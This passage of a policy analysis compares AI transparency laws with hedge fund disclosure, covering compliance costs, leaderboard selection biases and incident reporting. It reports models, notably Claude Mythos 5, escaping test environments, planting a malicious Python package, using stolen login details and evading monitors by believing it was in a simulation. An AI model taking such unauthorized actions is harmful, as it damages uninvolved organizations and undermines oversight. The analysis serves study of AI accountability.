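Shen and colleagues support transparency but doubt that current data rules achieve it. They describe three gaps between lawmakers' goals and the rules' results.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. For example, a person who wants to know whether a developer used her photograph needs a yes-or-no answer about that photograph, but no current data transparency law gives her a way to get one. A general statement that the data includes personal information is not enough. Even complete access to the data would not show whether a model is biased, because developers can correct for skewed data during training or introduce bias in other ways.

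The *enforcement gap* arises because someone has to check that the disclosures exist and are true. Nutrition labels, which advocates often compare with AI disclosures, have had this problem. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check, because an outsider usually cannot tell from a model's answers what it was trained on.

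AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. California's attorney general can probably enforce it under the state's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer could reasonably decide that ignoring the law is cheaper than disclosing something that leads to a copyright suit.

The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what people do. Home buyers in the United States receive as many as 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without stopping predatory lending. Disclosure also does little if customers have no alternative to switch to, which may be the case if every good model was trained on much the same material from the internet. Disclosure can also backfire. After US law began requiring food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky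 for companies than missing a trace.

Shen and colleagues recommend standard formats, a clear purpose for each disclosure, an agency with enough money to enforce the law, and help for journalists and researchers who can interpret technical documents for the public. They also suggest, without testing the idea, that more openness about data, including exclusive data deals, could help new companies enter the market, the opposite of what Engine predicts.

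Their criticisms are mainly about the benefits of disclosure, so they neither support nor refute the claim that it handicaps developers. They still bear on whether a rule is worthwhile, because a rule that achieves nothing does not justify even a small burden. The criticisms also apply less to some kinds of disclosure than to others. For example, Honigsberg credits auditor disclosure with improving hedge funds' reporting, and a client can check who the auditor is with one phone call.

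*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into outside systems, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, now calls this omission a mistake.

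### Compliance costs and development budgets

Neither Perault nor Engine estimates what disclosure costs. The closest figures concern the EU's high-risk rules, which require far more than disclosure. In TechRound's *Experts Comment*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, estimates that becoming a provider of a high-risk system costs €200,000 to €500,000 at first and €80,000 to €150,000 a year afterwards. Companies that sell security and compliance products have some incentive to give high estimates.

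Even these costs would be small for the companies that SB 53 covers. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Hogue-Spears's highest figure plus the first annual cost is €650,000, or roughly $750,000. That is about half a percent of the cost of one such training run, and a developer also pays for salaries, failed experiments and serving customers.

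For a start-up that spends $2 million a year, the same $750,000 would be more than a third of its budget. This supports Perault's point that fixed costs hurt small companies most. But a computing threshold exempts most small companies from the rules, because they can't afford that much computing, and a company that can would also have the money to write a safety report.

A disclosure law also adds less than the full cost of producing the documents, because developers would do some of that work without it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills with international rules and voluntary commitments. The stricter state bills failed, and those that passed were modest and resembled what the industry already did. If a developer spends $2 million a year on its safety framework and would have spent $1.8 million without the law, the law costs it $200,000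 a year. The developer does lose the freedom to stop publishing, which could become valuable if competition intensifies.

If writing a report delayed a model by a month, the developer could lose customers worth far more than the report cost. But SB 53 does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, and they can publish the report the same day. A system card, the technical description that many developers already publish, counts as the report if it contains the required information.

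### What surveys and privacy law can tell us

In a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade association for app makers, 58% of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed their launches, TechRound reports. Respondents reported average losses ranging from €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm, which ACT attributed to legal uncertainty.

Developers know their own schedules, so their answers deserve some weight. But the companies that had the most trouble with regulation also had the most reason to answer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers had a delay. If 30% of those respond and only 5% of the others do, the survey will contain 60 delayed developers and 40 others, so 60% of respondents will have had delays, compared with 20% of all developers. TechRound does not say how many developers answered or how ACT recruited them, so readers cannot tell how large this bias might be. The question also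 covered regulation in general, and the losses come from uncertainty about the law, which is different from the cost of publishing information.

Studies of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), are more rigorous because they use company accounts. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) reviews them. One study of 61 countries found that companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. Other research found that some companies moved from radical new products to incremental improvements.

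These results support Perault's claim that regulation can favour large companies. If a company kept 10% of its sales as profit, an 8% fall in profit would equal 0.8% of its original sales. That is a modest sum, but losing it could be serious for a firm with thin margins.

However, the GDPR also restricts how companies collect and use personal data, and a company that can no longer use some of its data may earn less even if disclosing its practices costs nothing. The GDPR's effect on earnings is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of an AI safety report, just as the effect of the EU's UCITS rules, which limit what funds may buy, is a poor estimate of the cost of publishing a fund's holdings.

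Vinals Musquera and Brennen conclude that the evidence on regulation and innovation is mixed. They also warn of survivorship bias, which could hide harm here because companies that a rule put out of business would be missing from the data.

There is more consistent evidence that *uncertain* rules discourage investment, especially by small companies. For example, the first company to introduce a new kind of medical device spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the companies that follow, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish clear criteria. Uncertainty could also affect AI disclosure. AB 2013's vague wording protects trade secrets but leaves developers guessing how much they must reveal. Perault's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also largely about uncertainty, although New York's decision to follow California has reduced the problem. Vinals Musquera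 and Brennen argue that the December 2025 executive order may be adding to the uncertainty by threatening to overturn state laws without replacing them.

### Separating disclosure from everything else

Much of the evidence for a handicap concerns duties that have little to do with disclosure. The table separates the main ones.

| Duty | Main cost to the developer | What a competitor could learn |
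|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and risk summaries | Staff time and legal review | Safety methods and some test results |
| Follow the published framework | Testing, security and possible delays | Nothing |
| Report incidents and internal risks in confidence | Staff time | Nothing, unless someone leaks the reports |
| Publish a training-data summary | Tracing sources and exposure to lawsuits | Depends on the detail |
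| Mark AI-generated content | Engineering, and small changes to the output | Nothing about how the developer trained the model |
| Meet the EU's high-risk rules | Quality management and monitoring | Little |

The AI Act calls marking content a transparency obligation, so marking is easily confused with disclosure. Developers must embed a signal that lets software recognize AI-generated text, images or sound. For plain text, this usually means nudging the model toward certain words. Slaughter and May report that users were angry when Anthropic announced that it would do this. Their anger may have been justified, but it was about a change to the product, and Anthropic did not have to reveal anything that would help a competitor.

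SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each failure. The law sets no minimum standard for what a developer must promise in its framework, so one that promises extensive testing takes on more cost and legal risk than one that promises little. If SB 53 slows a careful developer down, the cause may be having to keep its promises rather than having to publish them.

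### Do the most open developers fall behind?

One could also compare how much developers disclose with how good their models are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although they also changed some of the questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

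As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. IBM, the most open company in the index, does not compete with them at the frontier, which an opponent of disclosure could cite as evidence. But the least open companies do not lead the frontier either, and a supporter could cite xAI as an example.

Neither comparison shows how disclosure affects capability. IBM sells largely to businesses, which may demand more documentation and have less need for the most powerful model. The leading developers have far more computing power than most of their rivals, which would help them however much they disclosed. Capability may also determine how much a developer discloses, as success seems to do for some hedge fund managers. A developer that is behind may publish more to win users, while the leader has less need to.

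The index also mostly measures what companies chose to reveal before the new laws took effect. A company that discloses voluntarily can withhold whatever would help its rivals most, but the law might require it to reveal that too. The scores are therefore weak evidence about compulsory disclosure.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. Chinese models with downloadable weights are now some months behind the best American models, most of which are closed. This suggests that a developer can publish its methods and stay competitive. But these Chinese developers might have done better by keeping their methods secret, or they might have fallen further behind without the users and outside improvements that openness attracted. A company that is catching up also has less to lose from publishing than the leader does.

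Comparing AI progress before and after the laws has the same weakness. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that AI made "striking advances" in the year after California passed SB 53, in areas from mathematics to coding. The law did not stop progress, but nobody knows how fast the same developers would have advanced without it, and computing power and investment were growing at the same time.

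## Which selection effects could make opaque AI developers look stronger?

Hedge fund databases are misleading mainly because managers choose what to report. AI developers also choose which models to release, which test results to publish and, outside a few legal duties, which accidents to disclose. Most of the biases that make hedge funds look better than they are therefore have a counterpart in AI. Some can make a developer look more capable than it is, and others can make it look safer.

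| Hedge fund error | Counterpart in AI | Evidence | Effect on the developer's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivorship bias | Abandoned training runs, cancelled models, closed start-ups | Plausible, size unknown | More capable |
| Incubation bias | Many private variants, one public score | Documented | More capable |
| Backfill bias | Votes from before the developer chose what to release | Documented, now partly corrected | More capable |
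| Delisting bias | Models that a leaderboard retires | Documented, direction unclear | Either way |
| Self-selection | Developers choosing which results and reviews outsiders see | Some cases documented | More capable or safer |
| Tail risk | Rare failures that testing has not triggered | Documented | Safer |

### Failures that leave no record

A model may stop improving halfway through training, or the finished version may be no better than its predecessor. The developer can then cancel the release without announcing it, so outsiders see only the models that worked.

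Suppose a developer trains five models at $100 million each and releases only the best. Producing that model cost $500 million, but if the developer publishes only the cost of the successful run, it looks five times as efficient as it is. In its V3 technical report (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Quoting that figure as the model's full cost is the same mistake as averaging the returns of only the surviving hedge funds.

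Leaving out cancelled models distorts estimates of cost and reliability more than estimates of quality, because customers use only the released models and the cancelled ones don't make those worse. Clients of failed hedge funds, by contrast, lost money.

A comparison of open and secretive AI developers could make the secretive ones look stronger if it misses secretive start-ups that failed. Imagine 40 start-ups that keep everything private and 40 that let anyone download their models. In each group, four build a strong model and the other 36 shut down. The failed open start-ups' models stay online, while most people never hear of the failed secretive start-ups. An observer would count four successes among 40 open developers and four among only four secretive ones, although the success rate was 10% in both groups.

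The size of this effect in practice is unknown. Hedge fund researchers have records of many dead funds, but there is no comparable archive of abandoned training runs.

### The best of many private variants

The best evidence of private trials comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

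1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)),

so a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time.

Ratings are noisy because they depend on a limited number of votes. If a model faces equally good opponents 1,000 times, the standard deviation of its win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. One rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate, so the standard deviation of its rating is about 11 points.

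Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants of a model, each with a score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, and publishes only the highest score. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. The same calculation applies to a sponsor who starts several hedge funds and shows investors only the best performer.

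| Equal variants tested | Expected overstatement, with a noise of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers were doing this. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 live match-ups between January and March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models.

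Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on a separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. The site published scores only for models that developers released, so the public never saw the other variants' scores.

The researchers then tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could publish only the higher score would have gained several places in both cases, and in the first case without improving the model.

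LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. With margins of about ±20 points, identical copies should differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer can benefit from ordinary noise alone by picking the higher score, so the objection does not answer the researchers' main point.

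LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports an effect of about this size. With 3,000 votes, the noise falls to about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

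Some of the gain may be real. If the variants' true quality and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant. About half of that lead is luck, and the rest is better quality. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best version, and users do benefit from this, but in this example the public score would still overstate the model's quality by about 11 points.

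An error of 10 or 15 points makes little difference to someone choosing a model, because it corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. It matters more for rank, because the top models are often close together and developers advertise first place. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

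### What the leaderboard changed

Until then, LMArena had listed a newly released model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The public score therefore included votes cast before the developer chose which model to release. This is almost the same backfill bias as in the hedge fund databases.

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. This helps more if Arena then drops the old votes, as Jorion and Schwarz do with backfilled returns. Suppose the winning variant's score is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes, and the variant then receives 2,000 new ones. The expected error is 5 points if Arena averages all 3,000 votes and zero if it counts only the new ones.

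The policy also addresses a problem that came to light with Llama 4, when Meta entered a different version from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer that wants an early score must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

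Under its current policy, Arena still lets developers test several variants in private and gives the results only to them, so readers cannot tell whether a score belongs to the only variant tested or the best of thirty. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Even without those changes, anyone can retest a released model, so the inflated part of its score need not last, whereas an investor can't rerun a hedge fund's past ten years.

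The best-documented case of private trials involves Meta, which is unusually open in another respect because it lets anyone download its Llama models. Publishing a model does not reveal how many versions the developer tried first.

### Learning from the leaderboard, and leaving it

Closed developers may also have had an advantage on the leaderboard because they saw more of its visitors' requests. A company that served a model through its own system saw every request visitors sent to that model. When an outside company hosted the model, as often happened with open ones, the developer had to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a fifth of the records involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of the data went to developers of closed models.

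To test whether Arena data helped, researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different shares of that data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks hardly improved, so the training had mostly fitted the model to the preferences of Arena's users.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, not the live site. The researchers note that results on the two are 98.6% correlated, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on data chosen to resemble the test. The experiment shows that a developer could gain a lot from the data, but it does not show that Google or OpenAI did.

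Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in the leaderboard's match-ups without any announcement, while the official list of retired models contained 47. Of the 205, 64% were open models. A retired model keeps a rating based on older opponents and requests, so its rank becomes less reliable over time and could be too high or too low. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

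### Benchmarks chosen after the results are in

A developer that announces a new model usually publishes the model's scores on several standard tests, or benchmarks, and can choose which scores to show after seeing the results.

Suppose two developers' models are equally good on average. On each of ten benchmarks, the gap between them varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model did best against the rival, its model will appear ahead by an average of 2.2 points. Every published score would be true, and the rival could make its own model appear ahead in the same way.

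Selective reporting may make developers' benchmark results look stronger, but outsiders can seldom confirm it because they rarely know which tests a developer ran and left out. Singh and colleagues could count private variants only because the variants appeared on a public site. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had dropped a safety test after a disappointing result. A law requiring a summary of safety tests would help only if the developer had to list the tests before running them or someone independent could see the full set.

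### Why reporting accidents can make a developer look dangerous

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

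Anthropic's first search missed some records. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August while gathering material for an outside investigation. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

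Consider what this does to a public count of accidents. The number people hear about is

accidents that happened × share the developer finds × share it publishes.

Suppose developer A has 5 accidents, finds 4 of them and publishes all 4. Developer B has 20, finds 5 and publishes 1. To the public, A looks four times as dangerous as B, although B had four times as many accidents. Searching harder and publishing more both make a developer's record look worse, so developers have a reason to avoid both.

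First accounts can also be too mild. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

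A developer that didn't recheck its records after publishing the first account would have left the milder version uncorrected. Even Anthropic's revised count may be incomplete, since Claude did much of the reviewing. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. But the wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked.

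Other disclosures also hurt a developer's reputation. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A competitor that had the same gap but published no report would have attracted no criticism.

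Testing by someone other than the developer can reduce the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity task and published the results in August 2026. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards, so these results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the public learned of these runs without Anthropic having to search for them.

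### A clean test record and a rare failure

The incidents also resemble the hidden tail risk of a fund that sells crash insurance. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not indicate misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The three incidents from the first search involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the records searched. This is only an average, because the runs differed greatly. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even then, 1,000 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

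A developer that publishes all its tests can have this problem too, because it may never have tried the dangerous situation, but publishing the tests lets others notice what is missing. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 record so that outsiders could build on its analysis, and it has since added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks.

### What reviewers saw and the public did not

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, compare Anthropic's public safety claims with unpublished evidence. METR's reviews are the clearest available view of what a developer's own reports leave out.

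The first problem METR (2026) found in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that the section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions.

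Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models still had limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view.

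METR's two November reviews concerned the speed of research. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. That version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with 1.97 but gave readers no idea how close the figure was to two.

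In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the larger of the two reviews. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

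This is the same trade-secret argument that hedge fund managers make about Form 13F, and it is believable here. Rivals could probably use evidence about why research has sped up to speed up their own. But a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a method or hides something embarrassing. METR could tell, and it had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing.

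The published part leaves a lot of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A year at 1.9 times the earlier pace equals about 23 months of earlier progress, compared with about 17 months at 1.4 times. The redacted evidence might have helped outsiders choose between these figures, although METR says much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

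Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR says none of the companies withheld information that mattered to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence about research speed probably reveals more about a developer's trade secrets than evidence about most safety failures does.

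Selection can also affect which reviews the public sees. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if many developers had this right and some used it, the published reviews would be mostly favourable, just as hedge fund databases mostly show funds whose managers wanted to be listed. Only developers that admit reviewers can receive a bad review, so the published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is weak evidence that its monitoring is worse than an uninspected company's.

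### Errors that make opaque developers look weaker

Secrecy can also hide strength, as when a successful hedge fund stops reporting because it has all the clients it needs. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed an internal system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. One of the models in the hacking incidents was also an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, and Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the company did not intend it for general release. An outsider who ranked developers by their public models would have slightly underrated Anthropic.

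The redactions in November probably had a similar effect. If the hidden evidence showed how Anthropic had sped up its research, publishing it might have made the company look stronger. In August, stating that the acceleration was less than twofold had made Anthropic look both slower and safer. An omission can therefore understate both a developer's capabilities and its risks, and whether it makes the developer look better depends on which of these the reader cares about.

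Unreleased models can also distort measured progress. Suppose a developer's best internal model scores 50, 60 and 70 in three successive years, but its best public model scores 50, 50 and 70 because the developer skips a release. The public sees a year of no progress and then a leap of 20 points, although the research advanced steadily. METR considered a related explanation for its lower estimate of 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do. If so, some of the apparent acceleration came from a starting point that was too low.

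Revenue and computing thresholds also create selection effects. California's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so the companies subject to them are already large and successful. Comparing them with smaller developers would make disclosure look harmless, or even helpful, although the law did not cause their success. The comparison could hide a real handicap from disclosure.

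Comparing a company with its own past can produce the opposite mistake. A developer's revenue might rise from $100 million to $500 million in one year and to $1 billion in the next, so that its growth falls from 400% to 100% just as the heavier duties begin to apply. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because few companies grow fivefold two years in a row, but an opponent of the law could blame disclosure. Shi faced the same problem when estimating the cost of Form 13F.

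## How far does the hedge fund comparison carry, and what would test it fairly?

Fund managers and AI developers both control most of the evidence about their own performance. They can hide failures, patents protect their ideas poorly, and success makes it easier for them to refuse questions. These similarities are reason enough to distrust simple comparisons between open and secretive developers. But they don't justify applying the size of any hedge fund effect to AI, such as the 2.7 points a year that Shi attributed to publishing stock holdings, because the two industries also differ in important ways.

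### What each disclosure gives away

A list of holdings reveals a fund's trades, so a rival who reads that the fund owns two million shares of a small company can buy the same stock that afternoon. A report on the fund's auditor and conflicts of interest contains nothing comparable to copy. Most current AI transparency duties are closer to that report than to the list of holdings.

| AI disclosure | Closest hedge fund filing | What a rival could copy |
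|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and risk summaries | Form ADV | Safety practices |
| Confidential reports on incidents and internal use | Form PF | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
| High-level summary of training data | A Form 13F that named industries but not companies | Very little |
| Exact training data and methods | Form 13F | Much of what makes the model good |

The difference weakens the claim that laws like SB 53 handicap developers, because SB 53 requires only the first two kinds of disclosure. The claim would be much stronger against a law that made developers publish their exact data and methods. California's AB 2013 comes closest, but it requires only a summary. According to CalMatters, it also covers systems released since January 2022, but the data behind a four-year-old model, like a fund's old holdings, is probably of little use to a rival.

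Copying would also probably hurt an AI developer more slowly than it hurts a hedge fund, but the harm could last longer. When rivals copy a trade, it soon becomes less profitable for the original fund. When they copy a training method, it still works for the developer that invented it, and the harm comes later, through lost customers. The rivals also need chips, staff and months of work to use the method. But a good training method could help them through several generations of models, while a stock tip is soon out of date.

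### What outsiders can check for themselves

Future evidence that disclosure hurts performance could be stronger for AI than for hedge funds, because outsiders can retest a released model but not a fund's past returns. A fund's reported returns may fall after a disclosure rule only because the manager has stopped inflating them. That explanation would not apply if developers subject to a disclosure law started releasing models that did worse on outsiders' tests.

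Outside tests provide much less evidence about abandoned models and rare harms. Claims that secretive developers are safer or more efficient therefore still have the same weakness as early claims about hedge funds, which relied on databases that left out defunct funds.

### People who never chose the risk

Hedge fund investors choose to invest, and the law mostly limits them to people and institutions that can afford a loss. Some collapses, such as Long-Term Capital Management's, endangered third parties, but the main losers had agreed to deal with the fund. The companies whose systems AI models broke into during tests in 2026 had not agreed to be involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as the models improve.

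This weakens the argument that the cost of disclosure to a developer is a good reason to oppose the law, though it doesn't affect whether there is such a cost. Suppose that secrecy raises a developer's profit by $50 million and leads to accidents that cost other people $80 million. A fund's losses would eventually reduce its clients' returns, but this developer's accounts would show only the gain. The people harmed also have no contract with the developer, so they can't demand information in advance as a large investor in a fund can.

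### Too few developers

Hedge fund researchers can study thousands of funds, but only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An early count in the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found just three models above California's thresholds.

Suppose six developers must disclose and six similar ones need not. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest gap they can detect that reliably is about

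(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.6 standard deviations.

A gap that large would put the average secretive developer ahead of about 95% of the open ones. Because the researchers would have to estimate the standard deviation from only twelve companies, the true figure is closer to 1.8 standard deviations.

| Companies that must disclose | Companies that need not | Smallest gap detected reliably, in standard deviations |
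|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 112 | 569 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the numbers of newly and already registered funds in Honigsberg's Dodd-Frank sample. The third row shows that adding thousands of small AI companies to the comparison would not help much. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard statistical methods may be unreliable when a rule affects only a few units, even in a large sample.

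If disclosure set developers back by half a standard deviation, a study comparing two groups of six would detect the effect only about 14% of the time. To be statistically significant, an estimate would have to be at least 1.1 standard deviations, more than twice the true effect. So finding no significant handicap would mean little, and any significant estimate would probably exaggerate the handicap.

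Measuring each developer before and after the law helps if developers' relative positions are stable. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two measurements, comparing six developers with six others could detect a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, but few measures of AI progress are likely to be that stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. However, ten models from one developer share the same staff, chips and policies, so they provide less evidence than ten models from separate developers.

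With so few competitors, one developer's disclosure can also change its rivals' results. Suppose disclosure cuts developer A's growth from 20% to 18%, and copying A's ideas raises developer B's from 20% to 21%. A researcher comparing the two would measure a three-point handicap, although A lost only two points. If B also had to disclose, and lost two points while A gained one by copying B's ideas, both would grow at 19%. A law that covers all the main competitors could therefore hurt each of them less than the comparison implies, but a rival that avoids the law would keep its advantage.

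The small number of developers weakens the evidence for and against the handicap claim, but doesn't make the claim more or less likely to be true. Lawmakers will probably have to decide before anyone has a conclusive estimate, though Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 is meant partly to generate evidence for later laws.

### Comparing companies around a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and places companies above that value under more scrutiny. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, a developer with $510 million would probably resemble one with $490 million in most other ways, so comparing companies just above and just below the line could isolate the effect of the added scrutiny.

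The main weakness is that companies may stay below the threshold on purpose. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found unusually many US companies just below the thresholds for several disclosure and governance rules. These thresholds depend on public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. In a working-paper version, they used how far companies went to avoid the rules to estimate that the rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. The published version covers three rules, and its estimates start at 1.2%.

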